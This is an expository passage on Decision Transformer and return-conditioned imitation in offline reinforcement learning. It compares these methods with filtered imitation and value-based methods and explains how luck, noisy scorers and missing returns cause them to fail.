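Chen and colleagues tested whether Decision Transformer merely imitates the best part of its data. They sorted the episodes by return, kept the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the steps and imitated those without labels, a method they called percentile behaviour cloning. On eight robot datasets, which included a reaching arm but left out the medium-expert data, imitating the best 10% averaged 56.7. The paper gives Decision Transformer's average as 56.1, although its eight listed scores average 54.9. The whole gap comes from one dataset for the arm, where filtering scored 33.1 and Decision Transformer 18.0. On the six datasets for the other robots, filtering averaged 61.6 and Decision Transformer 61.7.

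Bayes' rule explains why the two methods perform so similarly. If an episode can only succeed or fail, imitating the successes teaches a network the probability of each action given the state and eventual success. Decision Transformer learns the same probability when conditioned on the success label. With unlimited data and perfect training, the two policies would be identical.

Filtered imitation and Decision Transformer differ slightly when returns vary by degree. Filtering selects episodes whose total return passes a threshold, while return-to-go measures only the reward that follows each step. An episode that starts well and ends badly may still rank in the top 10%, and filtered imitation then copies the bad ending too. Decision Transformer is trained on those last steps with a low return-to-go.

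On Atari, imitation did worse with filtered data than with all the data. In Breakout, it scored 28.5 with the best 10% of the data, 73.5 with 25%, 108.2 with 40% and 138.9 with all of it. Decision Transformer beat every version of imitation in three of the four games, and in Qbert it scored about the same as the better versions. Chen and colleagues concluded that filtering works well when data are plentiful, but that when data are scarce, labels help a model generalise by letting it use dissimilar episodes.

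Brandfonbrener and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in theory. If filtering keeps a fraction ρ of a dataset's N samples, filtered imitation learns from ρN samples, while return conditioning learns from all N. Their upper bound on the return lost to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so keeping a tenth of the data raises this part of the bound by a factor of 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, if everything else stays the same. In long tasks where good episodes are very rare, ρ may have to be close to zero, which makes the increase much larger.

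Return conditioning also has disadvantages in the same analysis. The network has to learn how to act for every return, not just high ones, which may require a larger model and more data. It also needs enough examples of the requested return, while filtering can pool all episodes above its threshold. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect return conditioning to do better than filtering when low-return episodes still contain useful information about how to act. Their analysis gives upper bounds, which can't be used to predict which method will do better on a particular dataset.

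A likely explanation for the Atari result is the number of steps relative to the difficulty of the input. The hopping robot's state is a list of 11 numbers, but an Atari network has to learn to find the ball in an image. Filtering discards badly played games, even though they show the ball as clearly as good ones. The number of steps alone does not explain the result. The best 10% of an Atari dataset is 50,000 steps, while some medium-replay datasets have only 25,000 in total, by Chen and colleagues' count, and filtering worked well on this type of data.

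Filtering also fails on very small sets of human demonstrations. One D4RL task, in which a robot hand turns a pen, has just 25 of them, so the best tenth is two or three. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022), a library that reimplements many offline methods, reports a score of 27.0 for imitating the best tenth and 71.0 for imitating everything. Decision Transformer scored 67.7, so it avoided the damage from filtering but did not improve on plain imitation.

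Results from much larger Atari datasets complicate the explanation. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single model on 41 games, with about 100 million steps per game. The best tenth is about 10 million steps per game, roughly 20 times the full dataset Chen and colleagues used for each game. With this much data, filtering improved unlabelled imitation. But a Decision Transformer trained on all the data still scored higher than both filtered imitation and a Decision Transformer trained on the filtered data.

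The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the label. First, training took so much computation that Lee and colleagues ran each model only once. Second, their Decision Transformer generates its own request at every step, favouring high returns as in Chen and colleagues' shortest-path experiment. It weights the highest possible return about 22,000 times as heavily as the lowest. Some of the advantage over filtering may come from these requests, which are high but still plausible for the current game.

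### The dispute over robot data

Three more studies compared the methods on the nine robot datasets. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) tested whether simple networks suffice. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) recommended Decision Transformer for delayed rewards and poor data. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) responded by adding filtered imitation to the same tests.

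| Study | Reward given | Decision Transformer | Imitation of best 10% | Imitation of all data | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmons and colleagues | Every step | 74.7 | 74.0 | 51.8 | 80.6 |
| Tarasov and colleagues | Every step | 73.8 | 69.3 | 50.4 | 78.3 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | Every step | 77.5 | not tested | 38.7 | 83.6 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | At the end | 76.6 | not tested | 38.7 | 40.8 |
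| Omori and colleagues | At the end | 75.4 | 78.2 | 38.7 | 40.8 |

CQL outscores Decision Transformer in all three comparisons with normal rewards, contrary to the 2021 result. Chen and colleagues had taken CQL's scores from its original paper. Emmons and colleagues explain that those scores came from an earlier, faulty version of the datasets and are not comparable with newer scores. By 2022 other value-based methods beat Decision Transformer by wider margins. The best in Tarasov and colleagues' comparison averaged 92.9 on these datasets.

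Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a two-layer network with 1,024 units per layer. It received the current state and the average reward still to come, with no history. It averaged 71.7 on the nine datasets, close to Decision Transformer's 74.7. The comparison is slightly biased in favour of the simple network and filtered imitation, because Emmons and colleagues tuned both thoroughly but copied Decision Transformer's scores from the 2021 paper.

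*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* attributes this result to the return label, but filtered imitation scored 74.0 without one. The results show that a method needs to use the rewards somehow, and selecting the data by reward worked as well as conditioning the network on it.

Emmons and colleagues also varied the requested return for the walking robot. Its medium-expert data contain a group of mediocre episodes and a group of expert ones. A request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105. The network could reproduce either group but nothing in between, so the label worked like a filter that the operator sets when running the network. Chen and colleagues had found that returns followed requests almost exactly for this robot, but they used the medium-replay data, which cover a wide range of skill.

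On human demonstrations of kitchen tasks, conditioning on return hurt performance. Imitating all the demonstrations scored 51.5 on average and filtered imitation scored 36.7, but the return-conditioned network scored only 1.0. Conditioning the network on a target final state instead of a return raised its score to 54.0.

Bhargava and colleagues ran much broader tests than Chen and colleagues and trained each model five times. With delayed rewards, Decision Transformer kept nearly all of its score while CQL lost half. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that delaying rewards may make the task unfair to value-based methods, because the final reward then depends on everything that happened during the episode, whereas CQL assumes the current state contains all the relevant information.

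They also used Robomimic, a benchmark in which a robot arm lifts or moves objects. When the data came from a partly trained program and the only reward was for success, Decision Transformer succeeded 88% of the time, plain imitation 57% and CQL 30%. With demonstrations by a skilled human operator, plain imitation beat Decision Transformer by 91% to 83%.

These results support Decision Transformer over plain imitation when much of the data is poor, but the main comparisons did not include imitation trained on filtered data. In a separate test with rewards at every step, Bhargava and colleagues found that imitation did best with the top 20–40% of the data, which suggests that filtered imitation would have been a stronger baseline.

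Omori and colleagues therefore repeated the delayed-reward tests with the same settings and added a small network trained on filtered data. For the nine robot datasets, they kept the best 10% of episodes. For the arm, they kept only the successful episodes, 244 of 1,500 in the lifting task and 716 of 3,900 in the other. Filtered imitation succeeded 89% of the time with the arm, compared with 86% for Decision Transformer. The filtered-imitation network also had about half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time.

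The evidence favors a tie over a win for filtered imitation. On the nine robot datasets, filtered imitation led by 2.8 points on average, while the scores of individual runs typically varied by about six. Most of that lead came from the hopping robot's medium-replay data, where filtered imitation scored 93.5 and Decision Transformer 71.6. Without this dataset, the lead is 0.4 points. Bhargava and colleagues had obtained 82.2 for Decision Transformer on the same data with the same settings, so chance may account for part of the difference. A tie is still enough for Omori and colleagues' practical argument, since filtered imitation is simpler and takes less compute.

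Chen and colleagues called filtering unrealistic because finding the best cut-off requires trying policies in the environment. That objection is weaker now that Omori and colleagues have used a single cut-off of 10% for all nine datasets. Decision Transformer needs a similar choice, the return to request, which Emmons and colleagues tuned for each task. However, changing the requested return doesn't require retraining, as changing the cut-off does.

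The case against Decision Transformer is less clear when rewards come at every step. Omori and colleagues did not test this setting, but they argue from earlier work that Decision Transformer is rarely the best choice in it. That work does show that some value-based methods are stronger, but not that filtered imitation is. In Tarasov and colleagues' comparison, Decision Transformer scored 4.5 points higher than filtered imitation. Omori and colleagues also limited their conclusion to robots that receive their state as numbers, so it does not cover Atari.

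Later redesigns of Decision Transformer may change this comparison. The January 2026 model by Wang and colleagues significantly outperformed the original on the robot datasets with rewards at every step. But Wang and colleagues compared it with value-based methods and other versions of Decision Transformer, so they have not answered Omori and colleagues' challenge.

### Separating the transformer, the history and the label

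Decision Transformer differs from ordinary imitation in its network, its use of earlier steps and its return label, so a good score for the whole method does not show which of these differences helped.

On Atari, Chen and colleagues tested the effects of the history and the label separately. They trained an imitation model without the label, using the same transformer and history as Decision Transformer. In a separate test, they kept the label but cut the input to one step.

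| Game | History and label | History only | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

In every game, removing the history hurt performance more than removing the label did. On the nine robot datasets, however, Bhargava and colleagues found no benefit from more than one step of history, and they suspect that longer histories caused overfitting.

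Bhargava and colleagues trained a transformer on the arm tasks with one step of history and no label, to separate the effect of the transformer from that of the label. They compared its success rate with those of Decision Transformer and a small network that was also trained without the label.

| Task and source of data | Small network, no label | Transformer, no label | Transformer with label |
|---|---|---|---|
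| Lifting, partly trained program | 65.3% | 77.9% | 96.0% |
| Moving a can, partly trained program | 64.7% | 48.7% | 92.8% |
| Fitting a square part, skilled human | 78.7% | 52.0% | 53.3% |

Switching to a transformer helped in the first task and hurt in the other two. Adding the label raised success by 18 and 44 percentage points on the program's data, which mixed successes with failures. The label made almost no difference on the skilled human's data, where every episode had the same label.

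Omori and colleagues also compared a Decision Transformer with their small network, training both on the same filtered data. The transformer did slightly better on the arm tasks, by 91% to 89%, but worse on the nine robot datasets, where it averaged 72.9 and the small network averaged 78.2. Siebenborn and colleagues likewise got better pendulum control when they replaced the transformer with an LSTM and kept the history.

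The best evidence for transformers comes from training on many games at once. Lee and colleagues' model improved steadily as they enlarged it from 10 million to 200 million parameters, while CQL did not improve with size. But CQL used a different type of network and a different training method, so this comparison cannot isolate the transformer's effect either. Bhargava and colleagues, using only four games and less data, found that adding data helped more than adding parameters. Five times as much data raised the average score 2.5-fold.

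Conditioning on a return label clearly beats unlabelled imitation when good and bad episodes are mixed, but it consistently beats filtered imitation only on Atari. On the robot datasets, Omori and colleagues' Decision Transformer scored 2.5 points lower when trained on filtered data than when trained on all of it. The transformer may therefore have learned something from the bad episodes, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Return conditioning has a practical advantage even where the two methods score the same. As Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out, it can produce several policies from one round of training, while filtered imitation produces only one.

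## When a high reward came from luck or a faulty score

The video games and simulated robots in Decision Transformer's main tests behave almost identically every time, so actions that earned a high return once will usually earn it again. In a random environment, a high return may be due to luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that conditioning on a high return can then lead a model to choose bad actions, and that more data does not correct the mistake.

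### A gamble labelled as a success

Their example is a single decision among three actions, with data from a policy that picks each action a third of the time. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. The other gamble never gives exactly 1, so an operator who requests a return of 1 rules it out.

Conditioned on a return of 1, a perfectly trained model takes the gamble a third of the time and the safe action two thirds of the time. Its average return is

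⅓ · (−2.5) + ⅔ · 1 ≈ −0.17

although the safe action would have earned the requested return every time.

These proportions follow from Bayes' rule and imply that the gamble earns a reward of 1 half the time. In 600 recorded decisions, the safe action would appear 200 times and earn that reward every time. The gamble would also appear 200 times but earn it only 100 times. The label "1" therefore covers 200 safe actions and 100 gambles. A larger dataset would have the same proportions, and a better model would reproduce them more exactly.

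The error arises because conditioning on the outcome also conditions on how the dice fell. Lost gambles have other labels, so every gamble in the episodes labelled 1 was a win. When the trained model acts, the dice are rolled again, and it loses half its gambles. Bayes' rule correctly gives the action that someone who earned 1 probably took, but the operator needs the action that will earn the most on average, and in a random environment the two can differ.

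Requesting the highest return in the data can be even worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between an action that earns 100 with 1% probability and one that always earns 10. Only the risky action ever earns 100, so requesting 100 always selects it, and the average return is 1. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, conditioning on a high return favours actions with a high upper tail rather than a high average.

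### How much randomness the method can tolerate

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Their theorem concerns an ideal model with unlimited data, in episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It has three assumptions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, recorded episodes earn the requested return with a probability of at least α.
- Near-deterministic dynamics: each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε. The starting state may be random.
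- Consistent targets: after each step, the request falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer.

Under these assumptions, the policy's expected return falls short of the request by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0, so the policy on average earns at least what the operator requests. If the operator requests the best achievable return, the policy is optimal.

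Here is a rough derivation of the main term. The chance that an episode contains a surprise is at most εH. Episodes with the requested return make up at least a fraction α of the data, so at most a fraction εH/α of them can contain a surprise. Each of these can add at most H, the highest possible return, to the error, which gives εH²/α. The guarantee is weaker for rarer returns because luck could explain a larger share of the episodes that earned them.

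The condition is hard to meet in long tasks. With 1,000 steps and α = 0.1, the bound is below the highest possible return only if ε is less than about 1 in 12,000. The bound describes the worst case, though, so a policy may do much better.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a one-step example in which this loss occurs. With ε = 0.1, action a₁ always gives a reward of 0.9, while a₂ gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The data contain both actions equally often. Only a₂ ever produces a reward of 1, so a request for 1 always selects a₂, even though its average reward is only 0.1. Here α is 0.05, so the bound is 2.2, while the actual shortfall from the request is 0.9. The bound is loose, but the example shows that its dependence on ε and α is correct up to a constant factor.

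A request for 0.9 would solve that problem. In another of their examples, no request does:

| Action | Share of the data | Chance of earning 1 | Share of all episodes that took this action and earned 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| a₂ | 90% | 10% | 9% |

When conditioned on a return of 1, the model picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always picking a₁ would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and conditioning on it makes the model pick a₂ about 99% of the time. Conditioning on 1 still does better than plain imitation, which would average 0.18, but a₁ is so rare in the data that its higher success rate only makes the model pick it as often as a₂.

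Yang and colleagues trained models on 1,000 samples from this problem and confirmed the result. Replacing reward labels with a filter did not help. Filtered imitation was just as indifferent between the two actions, because it also keeps the lucky successes of a₂ and discards its failures.

Randomness does not always do this much harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a simulation of a shop pricing 30 units of perishable stock over 20 periods with random demand. Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the optimal return, plain imitation 96.8% and CQL 92.6%. The survey attributes these results to short episodes and a recorded pricing policy that was already close to optimal. Good and bad luck also partly cancel over 20 periods of sales. When nine in ten recorded prices were random, Decision Transformer fell to 86%, while imitation stayed at 95% or above. The return label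 did little harm with good data but gave Decision Transformer no advantage over imitation.

### Why further rounds may not help

Upside-down reinforcement learning collects new episodes and retrains, which could correct such errors over time. In the table's example, it would do so if the operator always requested 1. With an ideal model, each round would multiply the odds of a₁ against a₂ by nine, raising the share of a₁ from 10% to 50%, then 90%, then about 99%.

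*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that the method need not converge to the best policy when outcomes are partly random. In the paper's example, the agent starts in state 0 and takes one action, which ends in state 0 or state 1. One action has a 60% chance of ending in state 0, and the other has a 60% chance of ending in state 1. Half the commands ask for state 0 and half for state 1. The best policy always takes the action more likely to reach the requested state, and succeeds 60% of the time.

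Suppose training starts from this best policy. Both commands are equally common, so the new episodes contain both actions equally often. Of the episodes that end in state 1, 60% used the action that favours state 1 and 40% used the other. The retrained model copies these proportions, so its success rate falls to 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4, or 52%. Neither further rounds nor more samples would change this result.

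The algorithm labels each episode with the outcome it reached, whatever the original command was. If an agent aims for state 0 but lands in state 1 by bad luck, the episode becomes an example of how to reach state 1. Štrupl and colleagues simplified the algorithm by leaving out its preference for the best past episodes, so a version that mostly stores and requests high returns may do better.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that these methods produce a policy with a close-to-optimal success rate after any fixed number of rounds if the environment is close enough to deterministic. Near some non-deterministic environments, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can make the success rate jump.

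In the limit of infinitely many rounds, near-optimality has been proved for two special cases, one where every relevant state has a single best action and one where episodes can start from every relevant state and command. The general case remains open. Mixing some random actions into the policy after each round allows a general proof, but those actions keep the policy from being fully optimal. This variant closely resembles Online Decision Transformer, which continues to train on new episodes. The original Decision Transformer corresponds to a single round. All these results assume unlimited data and a perfectly trained model, so they don't account for the errors of real networks.

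### Labels that leave out luck

Paster and colleagues address the problem by changing the label. They prove that an ideal model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if the label reveals nothing about the environment's random events beyond what the earlier states and actions already show. The actual return doesn't meet this condition, because a label of 1 on a gamble reveals that the gamble was won. They instead label each episode with the average return of all episodes with the same behaviour, which does meet the condition.

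Their method, ESPER (short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations), estimates this average in three phases:

1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. It trains against a second network that tries to predict each next state from the history and the cluster. The clustering network does well if its clusters help to predict the agent's actions but do not help its opponent to predict the environment.
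2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on the original episodes, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling example, the ideal clusters contain one action each. Every gamble that averages −2.5 gets the label −2.5, whether it won or lost, and only the safe action gets the label 1. Requesting 1 then always produces the safe action.

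Paster and colleagues also tested two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half the data come from a nearly perfect player, who can force a win, and half from a player who always uses the rightmost column and wins only if the opponent fails to block it. Either kind of win has a return of 1. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, new tiles appear in random places and the player earns 1 for building a tile worth 128. The scores below are each method's best, and no policy could average more than 1.

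| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper reports Decision Transformer's Connect Four result as 0.8 in its results table but as at most 0.2 in the text. The lower figure fits better with the 0.24 that a simpler return-conditioned network scored. In the game 2048, the operator could set ESPER's win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80% by changing the request. Increasing the data twentyfold brought ESPER's results closer to the requests but did not improve Decision Transformer.

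ESPER also loses little performance when there is no luck to remove. In a deterministic environment, each episode can have its own cluster, so the average is the actual return. On the nine standard robot datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2 and Decision Transformer 62.7 in the same tests. ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well. It also trains two networks against each other, which is sensitive to the settings, and the results depend on which clusters this training finds.

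Yang and colleagues raise several objections to ESPER. One is that when two very different behaviours have the same average return, they share a label and the policy mixes them. Another is that ESPER accounts for random states but not random rewards. This second objection may matter less than it seems, because the clustering network in the published pseudocode receives only states and actions. It therefore cannot separate lucky rewards from unlucky ones unless the luck also affects a state or a later action.

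They also found an error in the first version of the theorem. Suppose an agent makes two yes-or-no choices, and one cluster contains the episodes in which the two choices match. A policy that cannot remember its first choice learns to choose at random both times, so half its episodes belong to the other cluster. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require a policy with memory, although they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

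Dichotomy of Control, proposed by Yang and colleagues, replaces the return with a learned label. A network summarises the coming steps of an episode as a list of numbers, z, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history and z. The training objective penalises the mutual information between z and each reward or next state, given the history and the action. This is the amount z reveals about the reward or next state beyond what the history and action already reveal, so z can record that the agent gambled but not whether it won.

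Another network learns V(z), the average return of the episodes with label z, because z is not a return that the operator can request directly. Before an episode, the algorithm draws many possible labels and conditions the policy on the one with the highest V(z). In the choice between a 1% chance of 100 and a certain 10, the two actions' labels would have values of 1 and 10, so the algorithm would choose the certain 10.

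Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's expected return equals V(z) if the mutual information is exactly zero, the data match the environment's probabilities and training is perfect. In practice, the penalty makes the mutual information only approximately zero. The method still scored close to the best possible on the two-action problem where no return request works.

Dichotomy of Control was also tested on FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent often slips sideways. When 30% of the recorded actions were random, Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. At 70%, Decision Transformer barely improved on imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. Dichotomy of Control also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise, most clearly on harder ones such as the humanoid.

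A simpler alternative limits how much information about the future the label can contain, without separating luck from actions. Yang and colleagues explain that a strict limit removes information about what the agent did, while a loose one leaves in information about luck. Labelling each action by its estimated advantage is another way to average over luck.

### When the score is wrong

When a fixed function scores a single reply, the same text always gets the same score. Luck plays no part, so an ideal model conditioned on a high score will get one. But the operator wants good replies, and the score is only a measurement of quality. A bad reply that gets a high score by mistake is like a gamble that happened to win.

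Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are excellent, and the scorer gives all 10 top marks. It also mistakenly gives top marks to 5% of the other 990, or about 50 replies. About 60 replies then have top marks, and only 17% of them are excellent. An ideal model conditioned on top marks would write excellent replies 17% of the time, up from 1% in the original data, but the rest of its replies would be ones that the scorer overrates. For half the top group to be excellent, the error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1%.

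What happens next depends on whether the errors repeat. A human rater may give the same reply a different score on another day, and so may a language model that samples its judgement. Other errors are systematic, such as a classifier that always rewards a confident tone. Suppose the model from the example writes new replies, and the engineer scores them and trains on those with top marks:

| Share of excellent replies | Errors vary at random | The same replies always fool the scorer |
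|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 1% |
| After one round | 17% | 17% |
| After two rounds | 80% | 17% |

With random errors, only 5% of the poorer replies get top marks again in the second round, so most of them drop out. With systematic errors, every reply from the conditioned model already gets top marks, so the second round changes nothing.

Random scoring errors cause the same problem as the theorem's two-action example. Suppose one reply always scores 0.9, while another scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Conditioning on a score of 1 selects the second reply, even though its average score is only 0.1. With enough samples, a policy-gradient method would not make this mistake, because it weights each reply by its average score. Reward conditioning can get the same benefit if the engineer scores each reply several times and uses the average as its label.

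Requesting a higher reward also selects for larger errors. Suppose that quality and random error both follow bell curves of the same width. Half of a reply's lead over the mean score is then error on average, so a reply that scores two points above the mean is, on average, one point better than the mean. A narrower top quantile still contains better replies on average, but their scores overstate their quality by more. If Quark's scorer is noisy, a lucky score also stays with a reply in every later round, because Quark scores each reply once and keeps it in the pool.

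Averaging does not remove systematic errors in the score. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control would not remove them either, because those methods remove chance events from the label, and a systematic error is a predictable result of the text. Policies trained by reinforcement learning also exploit such errors, which is one reason for the KL penalty. Further rounds of conditioning can increase this exploitation if the reward threshold keeps rising, since the replies that pass may be the ones that exploit the scorer best. Reducing these errors requires a better scorer or a check by a different one.

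### Conversations and tools

Outcomes again depend on real randomness when a language model acts over several turns. In a conversation, the model does not control what the user writes next. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks that are random in practice, and they expect other agents to be the largest source of randomness in the real world. Tools add more randomness, since a search engine may return different pages on different days and a web service may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's request.

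Suppose a user asks an assistant an ambiguous question. If the assistant guesses the meaning, the conversation scores 1 when the guess is right, which happens 30% of the time, and 0 otherwise. If the assistant first asks what the user meant, the conversation always scores 0.9, because the extra turn takes a little time. Every conversation that scores 1 therefore contains a guess. A model conditioned on a score of 1 would always guess, and it would average 0.3 instead of the 0.9 it would get by asking.

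Even if an engineer left the user's words out of the training loss, the label on the assistant's words would still reveal that the guess was right. To avoid this, the engineer could run the conversation several times from the same point and label each choice with its average score. This is practical when the model is writing code in a test environment the engineer can reset. It is harder with human users, who will rarely have the same conversation twice, so the average has to come from similar conversations or from a model that predicts the score.

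## When the data rarely or never contain the desired return

Even when luck and scoring errors play no part, a model can achieve a requested return only if it has learned from episodes with similar returns. A fixed dataset may contain few such episodes, or none. It may also contain every step of an excellent episode, but scattered across mediocre ones.

### Choosing the target

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range to test how closely Decision Transformer follows it. On every task, the returns it obtained correlated highly with the targets. In the Atari game Seaquest, they requested a higher return than the best episode in the dataset had earned, and concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But its Seaquest scores were barely above random play, so this is weak evidence that it could exceed the returns in a dataset of strong episodes.

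Requesting a higher return can also make performance worse. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, trained a small network on the current state and the return-to-go. They requested returns of 70, 90 and 110 on the usual scale, where 0 is a random policy's return and 100 is an expert's.

| Robot and dataset | Request 70% | Request 90% | Request 110% |
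|---|---|---|---|
| Running, medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| Running, medium-replay | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Hopping, medium-expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |
| Walking, medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |

The medium policy is far below expert level, so all three requested returns are probably higher than nearly any in the first two datasets. Performance there falls as the requested return rises further above those in the data. The medium-expert datasets contain expert episodes, and the highest request works best on them, so no single percentage suits all four datasets.

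In 2026 Wang and colleagues wrote that practitioners generally start with a target return above the theoretical maximum, but warned that a target that is too high or too low hurts performance. An operator can find a good target by trying several in the environment, but offline reinforcement learning is meant for cases where such trials are expensive or dangerous.

A model can also choose its own target. Multi-Game Decision Transformer predicts returns and uses them to set it, as *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains. Lee and colleagues made this possible by changing the order of the sequence. At each step, their model sees the screen first, then predicts a return, and only then predicts an action. Returns are whole numbers from −20 to 100, each with its own token, so the model gives a probability for every possible return R. The algorithm then draws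 the target with a probability proportional to

P(R | history) · exp(10 · (R + 20)/120)

The first factor keeps the target plausible and the second favours high returns. Suppose the model considers only four returns possible from the current screen:

| Return | Model's probability | Factor relative to a return of 20 | Probability as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 1 | 12% |
| 40 | 30% | 5.3 | 32% |
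| 60 | 10% | 28 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 786 | 0.02% |

The algorithm usually requests 60, the highest return that is reasonably likely, and almost never 100. Here it applies the exponential tilt to returns instead of replies, with β = 12.

The resulting model averaged 126% of human performance over the middle half of the 41 games, while its training data averaged 101%. It beat unlabelled imitation in 31 of the 41 games. In several games, its three best episodes outscored the best episode in the training data. Separate networks, each trained on one game, still did better overall.

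Quark labels replies by reward rank, so the operator does not have to choose a target reward. Its best token always labels some replies in the pool, which means the operator cannot request a reward level that the pool lacks.

### A good return that almost never occurs

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem about luck assumes unlimited data, where even a rare return occurs often enough to learn from. They prove another bound for limited data, in which the return lost to imperfect training is proportional to 1/α, where α is again the return coverage. Coverage must now hold in every state, because the model must be able to continue towards the requested return from any of them.

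In long episodes, α can be extremely small even if nothing in the environment is random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a world of four states. The table gives the transitions that their probabilities imply:

| State | Action | Share of recorded choices | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | 50% | 0 | s₂ |
| s₁ | a₂ | 50% | 0 | s₃ |
| s₂ | a₁ | 10% | 1 | s₂ |
| s₂ | a₂ | 90% | 0 | s₄ |
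| s₃ | a₁ | 50% | 0.5 | s₃ |
| s₃ | a₂ | 50% | 0 | s₄ |

State s₄ gives no reward and has no exit. In a 20-step episode, the agent has 19 steps left after leaving s₁. It can earn up to 19 in reward through s₂, but only 9.5 through s₃, so a₁ is the right first action.

Conditioning on a modest return favours s₃, which is the wrong choice. To earn at least 3 through s₂, the behaviour policy has to choose a₁ there three times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Through s₃ it needs six such choices, but each has an even chance, so the probability is 1 in 64. A recorded episode with a return of 3 therefore probably went through s₃, and a model conditioned on that return will usually go there too.

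Only returns above 9.5 identify the better branch. With H steps, the probability of such a return is at most 0.5 · 0.1^(H/2). At H = 20, this bound is 5 in 100 billion, so the operator would need at least 20 billion episodes to expect one example.

Yet each transition on the way is common. Among 100 episodes, about 50 visit s₂, and about five of those choose a₁ on their first step there. Dynamic programming needs only these few examples to learn that a₁ earns 1 and leads back to s₂, and so to work out that repeating a₁ for 19 steps earns 19. Return conditioning learns from the totals of whole episodes, so it needs an episode that actually repeats a₁ for all 19 steps. Filtered imitation has the same weakness because it also selects whole episodes.

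Brandfonbrener and colleagues then tested whether neural networks can generalise their way around the problem. In their simulation, a point moves around a plane with a goal region in the centre. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. They kept this way of collecting data and changed only the reward:

- The dense reward is 1 in the goal region and declines gradually with distance from it.
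- The sparse reward is 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.
- The "ring of fire" reward is 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it, and 0 elsewhere.

Return-conditioned models did well with the dense reward, although implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-based method, did better. The return-conditioned models struggled with the sparse reward and never learned to earn a positive return with the ring of fire. The ring has a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal had usually spent more time losing points than gaining them. Its return was then negative, so the label did not show that it had reached the goal.

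The same failure appears in AntMaze, a D4RL benchmark in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Liu and colleagues list Decision Transformer's scores as 59.2 in the smallest maze and 0 in the medium one. The environment is deterministic, but the recorded behaviour is erratic. Good performance depends on combining parts of different trajectories. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods performed far better on these tasks.

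They found the opposite in the pen-turning task, where the 25 human demonstrations mostly earn high returns but cover few states. Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods tested, and one of those methods was highly unstable. The value-based methods recovered when given 5,000 expert episodes. Return conditioning can therefore be the better choice when the dataset is small but good, and dynamic programming can be better when it is large and messy.

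### Two good halves that never meet

More data would eventually solve the four-state problem, since the rare return does occur. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example of stitching in which even infinite data do not help. Each episode has two steps, and the data come from two sources:

| Source | Start | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, half its episodes | s₀ | a₁, leading to s₂ | a₀ | 0 |
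| First, the other half | s₀ | a₀, leading away from s₂ | any | 0 |
| Second | s₁ | moves to s₂ | a₁ | 1 |

The agent now starts in s₀. The best plan is to take a₁ to reach s₂ and then a₁ again to earn 1. The first source shows how to reach s₂ from s₀, and the second shows what to do there, but no recorded episode contains both steps.

Dynamic programming works backwards. At s₂, action a₁ earns 1, so s₂ is worth 1. At s₀, action a₁ leads to s₂, so that action is also worth 1, and the agent should take it. This works even though the two facts come from different episodes.

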